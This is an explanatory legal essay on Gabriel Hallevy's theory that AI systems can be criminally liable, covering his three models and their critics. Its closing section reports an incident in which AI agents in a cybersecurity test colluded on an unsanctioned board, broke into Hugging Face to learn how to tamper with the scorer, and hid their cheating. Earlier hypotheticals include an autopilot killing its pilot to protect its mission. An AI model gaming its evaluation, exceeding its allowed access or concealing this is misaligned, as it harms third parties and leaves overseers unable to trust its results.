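# Gabriel Hallevy's Theory of Criminal Liability for AI Systems

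## What Hallevy claims and the criminal law he starts from

When an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, a court has to decide who, if anyone, is guilty. The obvious candidates are the people who programmed, made or used the system. Gabriel Hallevy, a professor of criminal law at Ono Academic College in Israel, has argued since 2010 that the AI system itself can also be guilty under existing criminal law. Alice Giannini, who wrote her doctoral thesis on AI and criminal law, calls him the predecessor of almost all later discussion of the subject in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

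Hallevy's theory has three models of criminal liability. In perpetration-via-another, a person uses the AI system as an instrument, and the law treats that person as having committed the crime. Under natural-probable-consequence liability, a person is liable for an unplanned offence by the AI system if it was a foreseeable result of what the person did. Under direct liability, the AI system is the offender because it meets every element of the offence. Only this model depends on a claim about what goes on inside a machine, and it is why Giannini classes Hallevy as an "expansionist" about punishing AI.

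### The factory death of 1981

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, introduces the problem with a real death. This account follows the article's authorised Turkish translation, *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018). In 1981 a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory killed a 37-year-old man working near it. The robot had wrongly identified him as a threat to its mission and calculated that the most efficient way to remove the threat was to push him into the machine next to it. It did so with its hydraulic arm and went back to work. Hallevy then asks who should be held responsible for the killing.

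That account gives the robot something close to a motive and a plan. Other accounts describe an accident. According to Zyga (2009), in *Living Safely with Robots, Beyond Asimov's Laws*, the worker, Kenji Urada, entered a restricted zone at a Kawasaki plant to do maintenance on a robot and in his haste failed to turn it off completely. According to IFLScience's *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago*, he leapt over a safety barrier and reportedly switched the robot on by mistake. The two versions disagree about the switch, but in both a human mistake set off the accident. According to *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, a Reuters story in the Los Angeles Times, the International Labor Organization cited the 1981 death and attributed most robot mishaps to human error.

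Hallevy credits his facts to a 2009 article on robot safety by Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun. Weng's own publications page lists Zyga's piece, with the maintenance accident in it. So the threat and the calculation look like Hallevy's gloss. The gloss has lasted, though: Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, still drew on his telling of the death, this time from his 2013 book. (They also point out that a robot at a Ford casting plant had killed a worker named Robert Williams in 1979, so Urada was not the first.)

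Hallevy's legal argument doesn't need the anecdote, but the anecdote is a poor example of why direct liability is needed. A lawyer working from Zyga's description of the accident would ask about fences, training and the off switch, and would never reach the question of the robot's state of mind.

### What a crime is made of

Hallevy (2010), in *I, Robot*, starts from the standard criminal law rule that a conviction requires both an external element (*actus reus*) and a fault element (*mens rea*).

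The external element always includes conduct, which is either an act or a failure to act where there was a duty to act. Some offences also require particular circumstances, as handling stolen goods requires that the goods actually be stolen. Others require the conduct to have caused a result, as murder requires a death.

The fault element is the mental part, and it comes in levels. Suppose a driver hits and kills a pedestrian:

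- Intent: the driver was trying to kill.
- Knowledge: the driver had some other aim, but was practically certain that the pedestrian would die.
- Recklessness: the driver saw a serious risk of killing someone and took it.
- Negligence: the driver never noticed the risk, though a reasonable driver would have.

Strict liability ranks below these, and under it the prosecution need not prove fault. Speeding is a strict liability offence in many places, so a driver who honestly misread the speedometer is still guilty.

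Hallevy arranges the levels a little differently. He puts knowledge at the top and treats intent as an additional requirement for a few offences, although later in the same article he calls specific intent the strongest requirement of all. This arrangement helps his case because, if most serious offences require only knowledge and the rest require less, a machine that can know things meets the mental requirement for most of the criminal code.

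An accomplice, someone who helps or encourages an offender, can be guilty of the same crime. The accomplice's guilt derives from the offence that the other person commits. Many American courts also hold accomplices liable for any additional crime that was a "natural and probable consequence" of the scheme they joined, so a getaway driver may be liable for a killing inside the bank that nobody had planned. An old rule also covers people who commit a crime through someone who is not guilty of anything. If an adult sends a small child to steal, the adult is the thief and the child is called an innocent agent. Hallevy bases his two models of human liability on these rules.

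An offender does not have to be human either, since companies can commit crimes. Hallevy dates the first English case to 1635, after lawyers had held for centuries that a corporation could not offend. Corporate criminal liability is now routine. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article in the New South Wales bar's journal, Bar News, cites a 2019 review in which the Australian Law Reform Commission found, across 25 federal statutes, 2,898 offences that could apply to corporations.

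### The argument for direct liability

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, Hallevy's case goes like this:

1. An offence consists of its external element and its fault element, and a court may convict whoever meets both.
2. Moral understanding is not a further condition.
3. An AI system can meet both elements.
4. So a court can convict an AI system, unless lawmakers change the definitions.

Hallevy's argument depends on its first two steps more than their short treatment in his articles suggests. "No other criteria or capabilities are required," he writes, whether the defendant is a human being, a company or a robot. He supports this mostly by citing textbooks, but he also gives two examples. A spider and a parrot can both act, but neither can form a guilty state of mind, so the spider's bite is not a crime and the parrot cannot commit libel by repeating a defamatory sentence. These examples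 show that a defendant who lacks the fault element is not guilty, but they don't establish the disputed claim that nothing more is required of a defendant who has it.

Young children and people with severe mental illness are the awkward cases for the second premise. If a six-year-old deliberately pushes another child off a wall, a court still won't convict, traditionally because a child of that age does not understand that the act is wrong. That looks very much like a requirement of moral understanding.

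Hallevy says that one reason for exempting children from criminal liability is to keep them out of a harmful process and deal with them elsewhere, and he asks whether any such alternative exists for robots. An older reason is that children cannot tell right from wrong, but he replies that most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden. On insanity, he argues that an algorithm that works properly has no reason not to use all its analytical capacities, though he allows that a malfunctioning one might raise an interesting question.

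Hallevy's reply about right and wrong seems to concede, without his noticing, that liability requires some normative capacity. Otherwise it would not matter that the algorithm can sort the permitted from the forbidden. Sorting is also a thin form of that capacity, since even a spam filter can sort. He is left with a narrower premise, that prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant understands morality because courts presume it of adults and leave the defence to show otherwise. This describes trials accurately, but courts formed the presumption with adult human beings in mind, and Hallevy needs it to apply to machines too.

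Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of *mens rea*. Giannini notes that the term once meant blameworthiness in a broad sense, and that in American doctrine it has gradually narrowed to the specific mental state that an offence lists, such as intent. Hallevy uses the narrower sense. A lawyer who thinks culpability requires more than the listed mental state will reject his second premise, no matter how capable the machine is.

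### What Hallevy means by an AI entity

The third premise is about machines, so Hallevy has to specify which ones. In both 2010 articles he uses the computer scientist Roger Schank's list of five attributes that people expect of an intelligent entity.

The first is communication. The easier it is to communicate with something, the more intelligent it seems. One can communicate with a dog, but not about relativity, which one can discuss with a small child in simple terms. The second and third are self-knowledge and knowledge of the world, which includes learning about the world and using what was learned. The fourth is goal-driven behaviour. The fifth is creativity, by which Hallevy means only the ability to try something else when the first attempt fails. A fly that hits a window pane keeps hitting it, but the AI robot in his example tries the door.

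Hallevy wrote that most AI robots have all five "by definition". That was a generous description of robots in 2010, and his evidence for going further was weak. He reported that IBM had produced an algorithm called Blue Matter with the thinking capabilities of a cat, citing a web article headed "'Thinking' Supercomputer Now Conscious as a Cat". In the Akron version he also cited a 2003 IBM research report, but its title describes Blue Matter as a framework for molecular simulation.

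The five attributes matter very little to Hallevy's argument. None of them is an element of any offence, a point he makes about creativity when he observes that courts convict even the most uncreative people. The attributes describe the kind of thing he has in mind. He argues separately about whether such a thing can have knowledge or intent in the legal sense, taking the definition of each mental state and looking for a match in the machine.

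### How the claim changed between 2010 and 2019

Hallevy recounts the first half of this history in the preface to *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015). He meant his 2010 articles to open a discussion, and they drew dozens of comments. He then wrote *When Robots Kill* (2013), which he deliberately limited to homicide by physical robots that run AI software, treating the robots as offenders in their own right rather than as accomplices. He hoped that people outside law schools would read it.

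The 2015 book drops all of those limits and covers every type of advanced AI system, with or without a body, every type of offence, and every way of being party to one. Hallevy calls it the "final and full academic generalization" of the idea. Pattis, in the critical review *AI and the Criminal Law*, knew of no other book that attempted a systematic overview.

The book is also organised differently from the 2010 articles, which go model by model. It goes through the parts of an offence in turn, starting with the external element and then taking each level of fault. For each level of fault, it covers what the machine could be guilty of, what the people behind it could be guilty of, and how the two combine. Giannini finds the book more moderate in places than the earlier work, which had relied heavily on the likeness between AI systems and corporations.

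The most important change is in what Hallevy says he is recommending. *I, Robot* ends by advocating criminal liability for AI robots. Hallevy writes that it would be "outrageous" not to subject them to human laws as corporations have been, and after setting out his models and punishments, he asks what else is needed. In the 2015 preface, he writes that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on technological systems, "at least yet", but that if the basic definitions of criminal law stay as they are, "this odd consequence is inevitable". He presents this as what the 2010 articles had already argued, but the last page of *I, Robot* is hard to reconcile with that claim.

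The later claim is a conditional, so people who disagree about whether AI systems should be tried can both accept it. One person might conclude that courts should start convicting AI systems, while another might find that result absurd and conclude that legislators should amend the definitions, for instance by providing that only human beings and corporations can commit offences. Neither conclusion contradicts Hallevy's 2015 claim. To contradict it, a critic has to show that existing law already requires something that an AI system lacks, which is why the second premise is so important. Pointing out how strange it would be to try a machine no longer counts against his position, since he has called it odd himself.

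"Inevitable" still seems too strong, because meeting the elements of an offence does not automatically make something a possible defendant. By Hallevy's own account, courts declined for hundreds of years to treat corporations as possible offenders, and including them required a decision.

Four years later he returned to the subject in Hallevy (2019), *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles*, a short paper he also presented at a University of Lisbon conference on autonomous systems and the law. It offers the three models from 2010 as ways to cope with AI offending "within the current definitions of criminal law". The abstract does not call the consequence odd.

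## When a person answers for what an AI system did

A lawyer applying Hallevy's theory to a case would look for a guilty person before considering the machine. Three questions sort most cases:

1. Did a programmer or user employ the system as a tool for this crime? That person is then guilty of it through perpetration-via-another.
2. If not, did someone plan a different crime with the system, and did the system go further? That person may then answer for the further crime as well, under natural-probable-consequence liability.
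3. If nobody planned a crime, was anyone negligent? A negligent person is guilty only where negligence is enough for the offence.

If the answer is no every time, the case is close to what *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) calls a Hard AI Crime, in which a machine functionally commits a crime and no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability.

### The system as an innocent agent

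In perpetration-via-another, the machine performs the external element of the offence and a person has the fault element. The law completes the offence by attributing the machine's conduct to that person. Courts have applied the innocent-agent rule to more than small children. Bar News gives the Australian example of someone who imports drugs through an airline, where the airline is innocent and the smuggler is the principal offender.

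*A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam, 2022) retells two examples from Hallevy's 2010 article. In one, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn the factory down at night, when nobody is there. In the other, the owner of a household robot orders it to attack any intruder, and it does. Hallevy compares the owner to someone who sets a dog on a trespasser. Neither the programmer nor the owner physically did what the offence describes, but each intended it, and that is enough once the law counts the robot's conduct as theirs.

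In this model, Hallevy attributes no mental capacity to the machine. He thinks it is legally no different from the screwdriver a burglar uses to open a window. He limits the model to people who use an AI system without using its advanced capabilities, or who use an old system that has none. The model doesn't cover a system that decides to commit an offence from its own accumulated experience or knowledge, or one whose software nobody designed for that offence.

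Suppose the household robot has no orders to attack anyone, but concludes from experience that the postman is dangerous and knocks him down. This limit makes sense here because the owner never intended an assault, so there is no fault element to combine with the robot's conduct.

Hallevy's limit works less well when a person wants the crime and leaves the method to the machine. If the owner tells a very capable system to kill a neighbour, and the system works out how, its capability shouldn't reduce the owner's liability. A lawyer who thinks the system too independent to be an innocent agent might call the owner an accomplice instead. But the owner can be an accomplice only if the machine is itself an offender, which depends on direct liability. A court that rejects direct liability would do better to drop the limit and ask whether the owner intended the killing and caused it.

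### Objections from German law

Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the model altogether. In German law the equivalent rule, indirect perpetration, covers someone who commits a crime by dominating another person's will, for example by deceiving them. Kızılırmak argues that an AI system has no will that could be dominated, and that manipulating a system is not the same as controlling a will. The system also cannot act in the criminal-law sense. Section 25(1) of the German Criminal Code applies to a person who commits an offence "through another", and German lawyers take "another" to mean a human being, which excludes animals and companies and therefore machines too.

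Kızılırmak also finds that supporters of the model disagree about which machines it should cover. Some would apply it only to simple systems that depend wholly on their users, while others would reserve it for highly autonomous ones, because only those resemble a child. These are nearly opposite reasons for using the same doctrine, and Kızılırmak's complaint seems fair.

The programmer can still be liable. Kızılırmak imagines developers who leave all data about pavements out of a self-driving car's training because they want it to hit pedestrians. They are guilty as direct perpetrators, just as if they had used a gun. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, takes the same view of the International Criminal Court's statute, which covers crimes committed "through another person". Coco argues that an AI system is an actual instrument, not just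 comparable to one. The person using it is a perpetrator whether the crime counts as committed directly or through another person, so Coco thinks the distinction has little practical effect.

The objection about "another" has very little support in American federal law. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) (*Principals*, 2011), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would have been an offence had that person or another performed it directly. Here "another" refers to someone who might have performed the act. Nothing in the wording requires the go-between to be a person, and the official revision note mentions an "innocent agent or instrumentality". The difference in wording between § 2(b) and the German and Turkish provisions matters a great deal on this point, although Kızılırmak calls them equivalent.

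The objection that machines cannot act is weaker here too, because the test under § 2(b) is whether the act would be an offence if a person had performed it. But § 2(b) applies only to someone who "willfully" causes the act, a word Congress added in 1951, so it does not cover a careless programmer.

### When the system does more than anyone asked

Hallevy's main example of natural-probable-consequence liability is an autopilot whose programming includes protecting the mission. The human pilot switches it on, later sees a storm ahead and tries to return to base. The software classifies this as a threat to the mission and removes the threat, perhaps by cutting off the pilot's air supply or firing the ejection seat. The pilot dies, although the programmer meant no harm to anyone. (The plot is much like Hallevy's version of the 1981 factory death.)

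Adapting the getaway-driver rule, Hallevy asks whether a reasonable programmer or user would have foreseen the offence as a natural and probable consequence of their own conduct. Giannini separates three cases:

- No fault: the programmer planned no crime and took proper care. A conviction would be inappropriate.
- Negligence alone: the programmer planned no crime but should have seen the danger. The autopilot's programmer is in this position after failing to rule out taking human life to protect the mission, and is liable for a negligent homicide.
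- A planned crime that went further: the programmer sets a system to rob a bank, with no instruction to kill, and it kills someone who resists. Hallevy would convict the programmer of the robbery and also of manslaughter or murder.

The doctrine matters only in the bank robbery case, where foreseeability replaces the intent or knowledge that the homicide offence would normally require. Hallevy justifies this by arguing that setting out to commit a crime is already dangerous. In the autopilot case, ordinary negligence law is enough.

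Ordinary law also has limits, because negligence is not enough for most serious offences other than homicide. In another of Hallevy's examples, a security program determines that the best way to protect a computer is to enter websites it classes as dangerous and destroy any software there that it recognises as a threat. Offences of damaging other people's data usually require intent or knowledge, so a programmer who was only careless would probably not be guilty of any offence. Coco points out that negligence is generally not enough for war crimes either.

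Even where negligence is enough, a prosecutor would say it was obvious that an autopilot with no limits might hurt a pilot who tried to override it, while the defence would say that nobody could have predicted an ejection in a storm. Kızılırmak expects a higher standard of care from programmers and maintenance staff because of their expertise, and argues that complying with industry standards does not always rule out negligence. A manufacturer might also be negligent for failing to restrict what a product can learn after its release, but Kızılırmak warns against making that a general rule, since learning may be the product's purpose.

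### The fatal misdiagnosis

Hallevy's texts are inconsistent about whether the model covers negligence when nobody planned a crime. In 2010 he applied it to the autopilot example. In the 2015 book, as Giannini quotes it, the model is for "unplanned developments of a planned delinquent event". Kızılırmak also understands Hallevy to exclude cases in which nobody planned a crime.

Hallevy later discusses a medical system that has learned from past cases to diagnose disease. It misdiagnoses a patient, who is given the wrong treatment and dies. Hallevy supposes that the system itself was negligent, then considers whether its programmer is also liable. A programmer who had designed the system to kill patients would be guilty of murder through perpetration-via-another. This programmer had not, and Hallevy suggests that probable consequence liability "may be relevant". But his own definition of that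 liability requires a planned crime, and nobody planned one here. Giannini uses the example to illustrate the planned-crime case, which it doesn't fit.

One possible defence is that Hallevy meant the restriction to apply only to offences of intent, since his table of contents puts the definition in the part on general intent and the misdiagnosis in the part on negligence. Even then, the doctrine adds nothing to the medical case. Negligent homicide already covers a programmer who was careless in building or testing the system, and convicting a careful programmer would rest on the machine's mistake alone, as in the no-fault case.

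### An old doctrine, and a shrinking one

Kızılırmak argues that the model renames existing law. It corresponds to the rules on accomplices who go beyond the plan, and to crimes that carry a heavier penalty because of their consequences, such as a robbery in which someone dies. This description is right, but it is a weak criticism because Hallevy's whole argument is that existing law can deal with AI.

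A bigger problem for Hallevy is that parts of the United States have abandoned the doctrine. The Model Penal Code, an influential model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, leaves it out. Under the Code, an accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. If the offence involves a result such as death, the accomplice must also have the level of fault that the offence requires for that result. Many states kept the doctrine despite the Code.

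California was one of them until 2018, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1437 and ended the doctrine for murder. Prosecutors there must now generally prove the defendant's own malice, and cannot infer it merely from participation in another crime. The main exception is for deaths during certain serious felonies, including robbery, where the "actual killer" can still be guilty of murder without malice. Another participant can be guilty under this exception only if they helped with intent to kill, or played a major part in the felony with reckless indifference to human life.

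Hallevy's bank robbery would be an awkward case under this law. If the robot is merely a tool, a prosecutor could argue that the programmer is the actual killer, though this might fail because California courts have tended to read "actual killer" narrowly, as the person who personally kills. If the robot is itself an offender, the programmer is only a participant, and the prosecutor has more to prove. The choice between tool and agent, which Coco finds unimportant in international law, could therefore matter in a state murder trial.

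### Many programmers and a hardware maker

To hold a person liable for what an AI system did, a prosecutor must find the right person, and Kim (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Crime*, doubts that a prosecutor can. In a passage that Giannini quotes, Kim writes that attributing each line of code to individual programmers would be "a monumental task", and that Hallevy neglects the makers of hardware.

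Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam make the same objection with an example. A company with 2,000 programmers develops a self-driving car and outsources the hardware to a cheap manufacturer with a history of safety violations. The car kills a woman. They argue that the manufacturer would not be liable under any of Hallevy's models, even though its poor safety record may have contributed to her death. They add that if the code is open source, outsiders may have changed it after its release.

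The point about hardware is the weaker one. Hallevy's 2015 preface lists manufacturers among the possible defendants, and a negligent manufacturer can be guilty of homicide without any special model for AI. It would be enough for a prosecutor to prove that one executive knew about the supplier's record, used its parts anyway and thereby caused the death. The prosecutor would not have to account for every line of code. The company might be liable too.

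But sometimes nobody can identify the mistake. When Google's Gemini told a student who wanted homework help, "Please die", Kızılırmak thinks it nearly impossible to say whether the cause was the training data, the safety mechanisms, a misreading of the student's input or a gap in testing. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, insulted and threatened users for several days in July 2025. Kızılırmak identifies a likely cause for that incident, a new instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Even when a system has many programmers, a prosecutor has a much better chance if the harm follows from one recorded decision than if it emerges from training.

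### Combining the models

Hallevy intends the models to be used together. A person's guilt doesn't excuse the machine, and he expects the combination to make criminal liability much harder to escape. If the bank robot was more than an innocent agent, the programmer would be liable for the killing under natural-probable-consequence liability, and the robot would be directly liable.

The programmer can also be an AI system. If system X programs system Y to commit an offence, and Y only carries out the instructions, X is the perpetrator-via-another and Y is its innocent agent. Because X is not human, convicting it under Hallevy's theory also requires direct liability.

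Giannini describes a more complicated version in which X programs Y to break into a computer. Y does so, but then intentionally uses the access to steal the victim's identity and commit a series of frauds. Y is directly liable for the frauds, and X is liable for them as a natural and probable consequence of the break-in X arranged. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam report that Hallevy also allows for cases in which an AI system plans a crime and a human carries it out.

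These combinations add defendants only if an AI system can itself be criminally liable. If it can't, X and Y are both tools, and the prosecutor has to ask who set X running and what that person intended or should have foreseen.

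## Testing whether the AI system itself committed the offence

A court following Hallevy turns to direct liability when no guilty person can be found, or when a prosecutor wants the AI system convicted as well. The court checks the elements of the offence as it would for any defendant, first the conduct and then whatever fault the offence requires. This assumes, as Hallevy does, that meeting those elements is enough for criminal liability.

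### Conduct

Hallevy thinks an AI system can easily satisfy the external element of an offence. Giannini quotes his 2015 book as defining an act as "any material performance through factual–external presentation", whether or not the performer is an advanced AI system. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam give his example of a robot that moves its hydraulic arm and hits someone, which is the conduct required for assault. A system that has a duty to act and does nothing commits an omission. Causation adds little difficulty because Hallevy uses the "but for" test, under which a robot caused a death if the victim would have lived without the robot's movement.

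Many criminal lawyers would object here, because the traditional doctrine defines an act as a willed bodily movement. Under that definition, someone who strikes a bystander during an epileptic fit has not assaulted anybody. Hallevy calls the need for will a "mongrel requirement" from the past and wants every mental question dealt with under fault. Giannini contrasts him with the criminal law scholar Johannes Keiler, who holds that conduct must lie within a person's control and reflect that person as a rational agent. In Keiler's view, the person having the fit lacks intent and has also not engaged in criminal conduct.

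The disagreement rarely affects a murder or theft trial, since a defendant who moved without willing it will nearly always lack the fault element too. It does affect strict liability offences, where lack of fault is no answer to the charge. Suppose a swarm of bees attacks a driver, who loses control and runs a red light. The usual answer is that running the light was not the driver's act. If Hallevy drops the requirement that movement be willed, he needs a separate defence for this driver.

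It is also hard to call the requirement a relic while claiming to apply current law. The Model Penal Code still bases liability on conduct that includes a "voluntary act" or an omission, and excludes movements that are not "a product of the effort or determination of the actor". Giannini also mentions the option of reformulating willed conduct to suit AI, as legal systems have already done for companies. A court might distinguish a robot arm that moved because planning software selected the movement from one that jerked because of a short circuit. That would still protect the driver without requiring anyone to believe that the robot has a will like a person's.

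### Awareness

Hallevy divides awareness into two steps. The system must take in factual data through its senses and then form a usable general picture from that data.

Hallevy illustrates the awareness requirement with a robot guard. When it detects a movement or a sound, it asks the figure to identify itself and checks the answer, voice and image against its memory. A human prison guard does much the same, but the robot can collect and analyse more data and never falls asleep. Hallevy concludes that AI systems satisfy the awareness requirement much better than people do.

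The point about sleep proves very little, since a security camera doesn't sleep either. The second step has to distinguish the guard from the camera, but "general picture" is vague. A motion-activated light also takes in data and uses it. Hallevy presumably would not call the light aware, so he needs to explain how much more of a picture the guard has.

Awareness in criminal law is also awareness of particular facts. Abbott and Sarch describe the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace for an art exhibition. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police took it into custody. The program performed the conduct of buying a drug, but it chose its purchases at random, and nothing in that process depended on what Ecstasy is. A current language model placing the same order could probably identify the drug and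 explain why buying it is illegal. A court therefore has to ask whether the particular system had registered the fact that makes its conduct criminal, because the answer will differ between AI systems.

### Intent and the foreseeability rule

Intent is harder for Hallevy because it concerns the future. He writes that a person may intend to become an elephant but cannot be aware of being one. Because intent, unlike awareness, cannot be checked against the facts in this way, he turns to the foreseeability rule, a substitute that courts use for human defendants. Under this rule, a court presumes that offenders intended a result if they acted with awareness and foresaw the result as very probable. An AI system can calculate that a move will very probably win a chess game, or that an action will very probably kill someone, and can act on the calculation. Hallevy concludes that a court can therefore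 presume intent for an AI system too.

Suppose a driverless delivery van is running late and comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow bridge. Its software estimates a 97% chance that squeezing past will kill the cyclist, but ranks that option first because it saves four minutes. The van squeezes past and the cyclist dies. Under the rule, the software intended to kill, because it had registered the cyclist, predicted the death and selected the manoeuvre anyway.

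But the death did not help the van keep to its schedule. If the cyclist had jumped clear, the van would have saved the same four minutes and driven on to the next address. A second van, programmed to kill this particular cyclist, would turn round if the cyclist jumped clear. Only the second van has anything like an aim to kill. The foreseeability rule gives the same answer for both vans because it depends only on the prediction and the choice, which establish foresight but not an aim.

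Foresight is often enough for a conviction. Under the Model Penal Code, causing a death knowingly is murder, just as causing it purposely is. The van's lawyer could argue that a 97% chance of death falls short of the practical certainty that knowledge requires. Human defendants can seldom make this argument because they don't attach percentages to their plans. If it succeeded, the charge would have to rest on recklessness.

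The rule is a bigger problem where the law requires purpose, as the Code does for accomplices. Suppose the van delivers a crowbar after its software predicts, with 97% confidence, that the customer will use it in a burglary. If a court presumed purpose from that prediction, any delivery system that predicts crimes well could become an accomplice.

Borrowing a presumption raises a further problem. Courts use it on people because nobody can observe another person's intentions, but everyone accepts that people have them. The presumption helps to identify which intention a defendant had. It cannot show that a machine has intentions at all, which is the point in dispute.

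Hallevy could answer that the rule is part of the legal definition of intent, so a court has no hidden fact to discover. This would work equally well for people and machines. But he would then have to show that each legal system defines intent this way, and some restrict even presuming intent. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge may not instruct a jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Hallevy's rule is narrower, since it requires actual foresight of a very probable result, but an American jury would still have to be free to reject the inference of intent.

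### Other ways to find intent in a machine

Other scholars also look for mental states in what a system does. Giannini writes that Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, like Hallevy, drop the requirement of a willed movement and concentrate on the foreseeability rule, although she classes them as moderates about punishing AI.

Abbott and Sarch propose a test for purpose based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, in which someone who intends a result guides their conduct towards it and adjusts when things go off course. By analogy, an AI system has the purpose of causing a death if it steers its behaviour towards the death and corrects for obstacles. Of the two vans, only the second does this. For knowledge, they look at whether a system is disposed to behave as though the fact in question were true.

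This is a better test of intent than the foreseeability rule, and it may be easier to apply to software than to people. An engineer who has the van's software and sensor records can replay the killing in a simulator many times with the victim jumping clear, which nobody can do with a human killer. The test's weakness is that simple machines also pass it. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course when the target turns, but few people would call the missile guilty.

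The philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997) suggests that the missile lacks the higher-order states required for moral responsibility, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. The essay begins with the 1981 factory death that Hallevy later used, but treats it as an industrial accident. It then considers HAL, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Dennett holds that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to something when doing so predicts its behaviour well, and that the chess computer Deep Blue already qualified. However, Deep Blue showed little sign of having higher-order states, which the film gives to HAL.

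Dennett's condition would exclude the missile, and probably both vans. But Hallevy can't easily adopt it, because no ordinary offence lists higher-order desires among its elements. A court that required them would be adding a condition that applies to offenders in general, and Hallevy's premise is that no such conditions exist.

### Negligence

Hallevy turns the test for negligence into three questions for a court, which would have a computer scientist's help in examining the learning process behind the mistaken decision:

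1. Was the AI system unaware of the relevant fact?
2. Does it have the general capability to become aware of such facts?
3. Could a reasonable person have been aware of it?

An expert could at least investigate the first two questions. In the case of the fatal misdiagnosis, the expert might find that the system missed a warning sign in the patient's scan that it had correctly identified in thousands of others.

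The third question depends on who the reasonable person is. If the system is compared with a competent doctor, it is not negligent when it misses a tumour no doctor could have seen, even if every rival system would have caught it. Another system might save far more patients than doctors do and still be negligent because it occasionally makes a mistake that a medical student would avoid. Comparing the system with other systems avoids these odd results but creates a different one, since the standard would rise with each new release and a system could become negligent without changing.

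Hallevy's definition of negligence refers to what a reasonable person "could and should" have noticed, but his third question covers only what such a person could have noticed. A careful person with unlimited time could notice almost anything. The word "should" limits how much attention the law requires, and for a machine, somebody has to decide how much checking is worth the delay and expense. The people who build or use the system usually make that decision, so an inquiry into the machine's negligence is likely to end up examining theirs.

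### Strict liability, defences and the missing threshold

Strict liability looks like the simplest way to convict a machine because it needs no proof of fault. Abbott and Sarch offer it as one answer to the objection that AI cannot have a guilty mind. They also suggest attributing people's mental states to the system, as the law attributes employees' mental states to a company. Neither answer supports Hallevy's stronger claim that the machine is itself at fault.

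According to Charney's *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a review of *When Robots Kill*, Hallevy requires even a negligent or strictly liable offender to be capable of forming awareness. Without some such limit, a faulty cruise control could be guilty of speeding under strict liability.

But Charney complains that Hallevy never clearly summarises the minimum capabilities an AI system needs. He calls systems with enough agency "strong AI" and leaves readers to work out what that means. She also thought that the technology of the time fell short of his own standard of awareness and volition, and that he attributed qualities to existing robots that they didn't have. This second complaint is weaker now, because AI systems have improved enormously since the book came out in 2013. The first still applies, because although more capable systems make it easier to say that some machine meets the minimum,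 a court dealing with a warehouse robot or a customer-service program would still need to know what the minimum is.

The same vagueness affects the defences. Hallevy likens a malfunctioning system to an insane defendant, and a system infected with a computer virus to an intoxicated defendant. The comparison with intoxication is useful if the virus only distorts the system's picture of its surroundings. If an attacker's code takes over completely, the system is better described as an innocent agent, and the attacker is guilty through perpetration-via-another.

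Malfunction is harder to assess. Doctors can usually distinguish a delusion from an ordinary bad decision, but a machine-learning system may produce its worst and best outputs by the same process, with no broken part for an expert to find. Almost every AI offender has a defence if "malfunction" means any behaviour the designers didn't want, but almost none has one if it means a departure from how the software actually works.

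### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had been given a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

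The case fits Hallevy's theory far better than the 1981 factory death does. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators also had around 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, which is a kind of evidence that prosecutors of humans never get.

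American federal law makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The agents clearly meet the conduct element as Hallevy defines it, since they got in and took data. Their conduct would probably also pass a reformulated test of willed conduct, because they selected these actions while working towards a goal.

To prove awareness, the prosecutor has to show that an agent had registered that the access was unauthorised. METR found one agent that stayed out because it classed the others' actions as malicious. This suggests that the relevant facts were available and that at least one agent drew the right conclusion from them. It doesn't prove that each of the 700 agents drew that conclusion, so a court would need to read each defendant's transcript.

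Intent is easier to show than it was for the van. According to the first account, which The Decoder attributed to OpenAI, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents looked for solutions, and others wanted shared infrastructure or login details. The difference hardly matters for the access offence, because on any of these accounts the agents broke in as a means to what they were after. The law treats a chosen means as intended, so the prosecutor doesn't need the foreseeability rule. The agents also pass Abbott and Sarch's test, since they coordinated for days and tried new methods as they went.

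Many of the agents hid their cheating because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail them if it was obvious. That mistake is no defence, just as a burglar is still guilty of burglary if the safe turns out to be empty. The motive would matter more if the charge were a fraud that required an intention to deceive a person, because the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They mostly tried to hide the cheating from the scorer.

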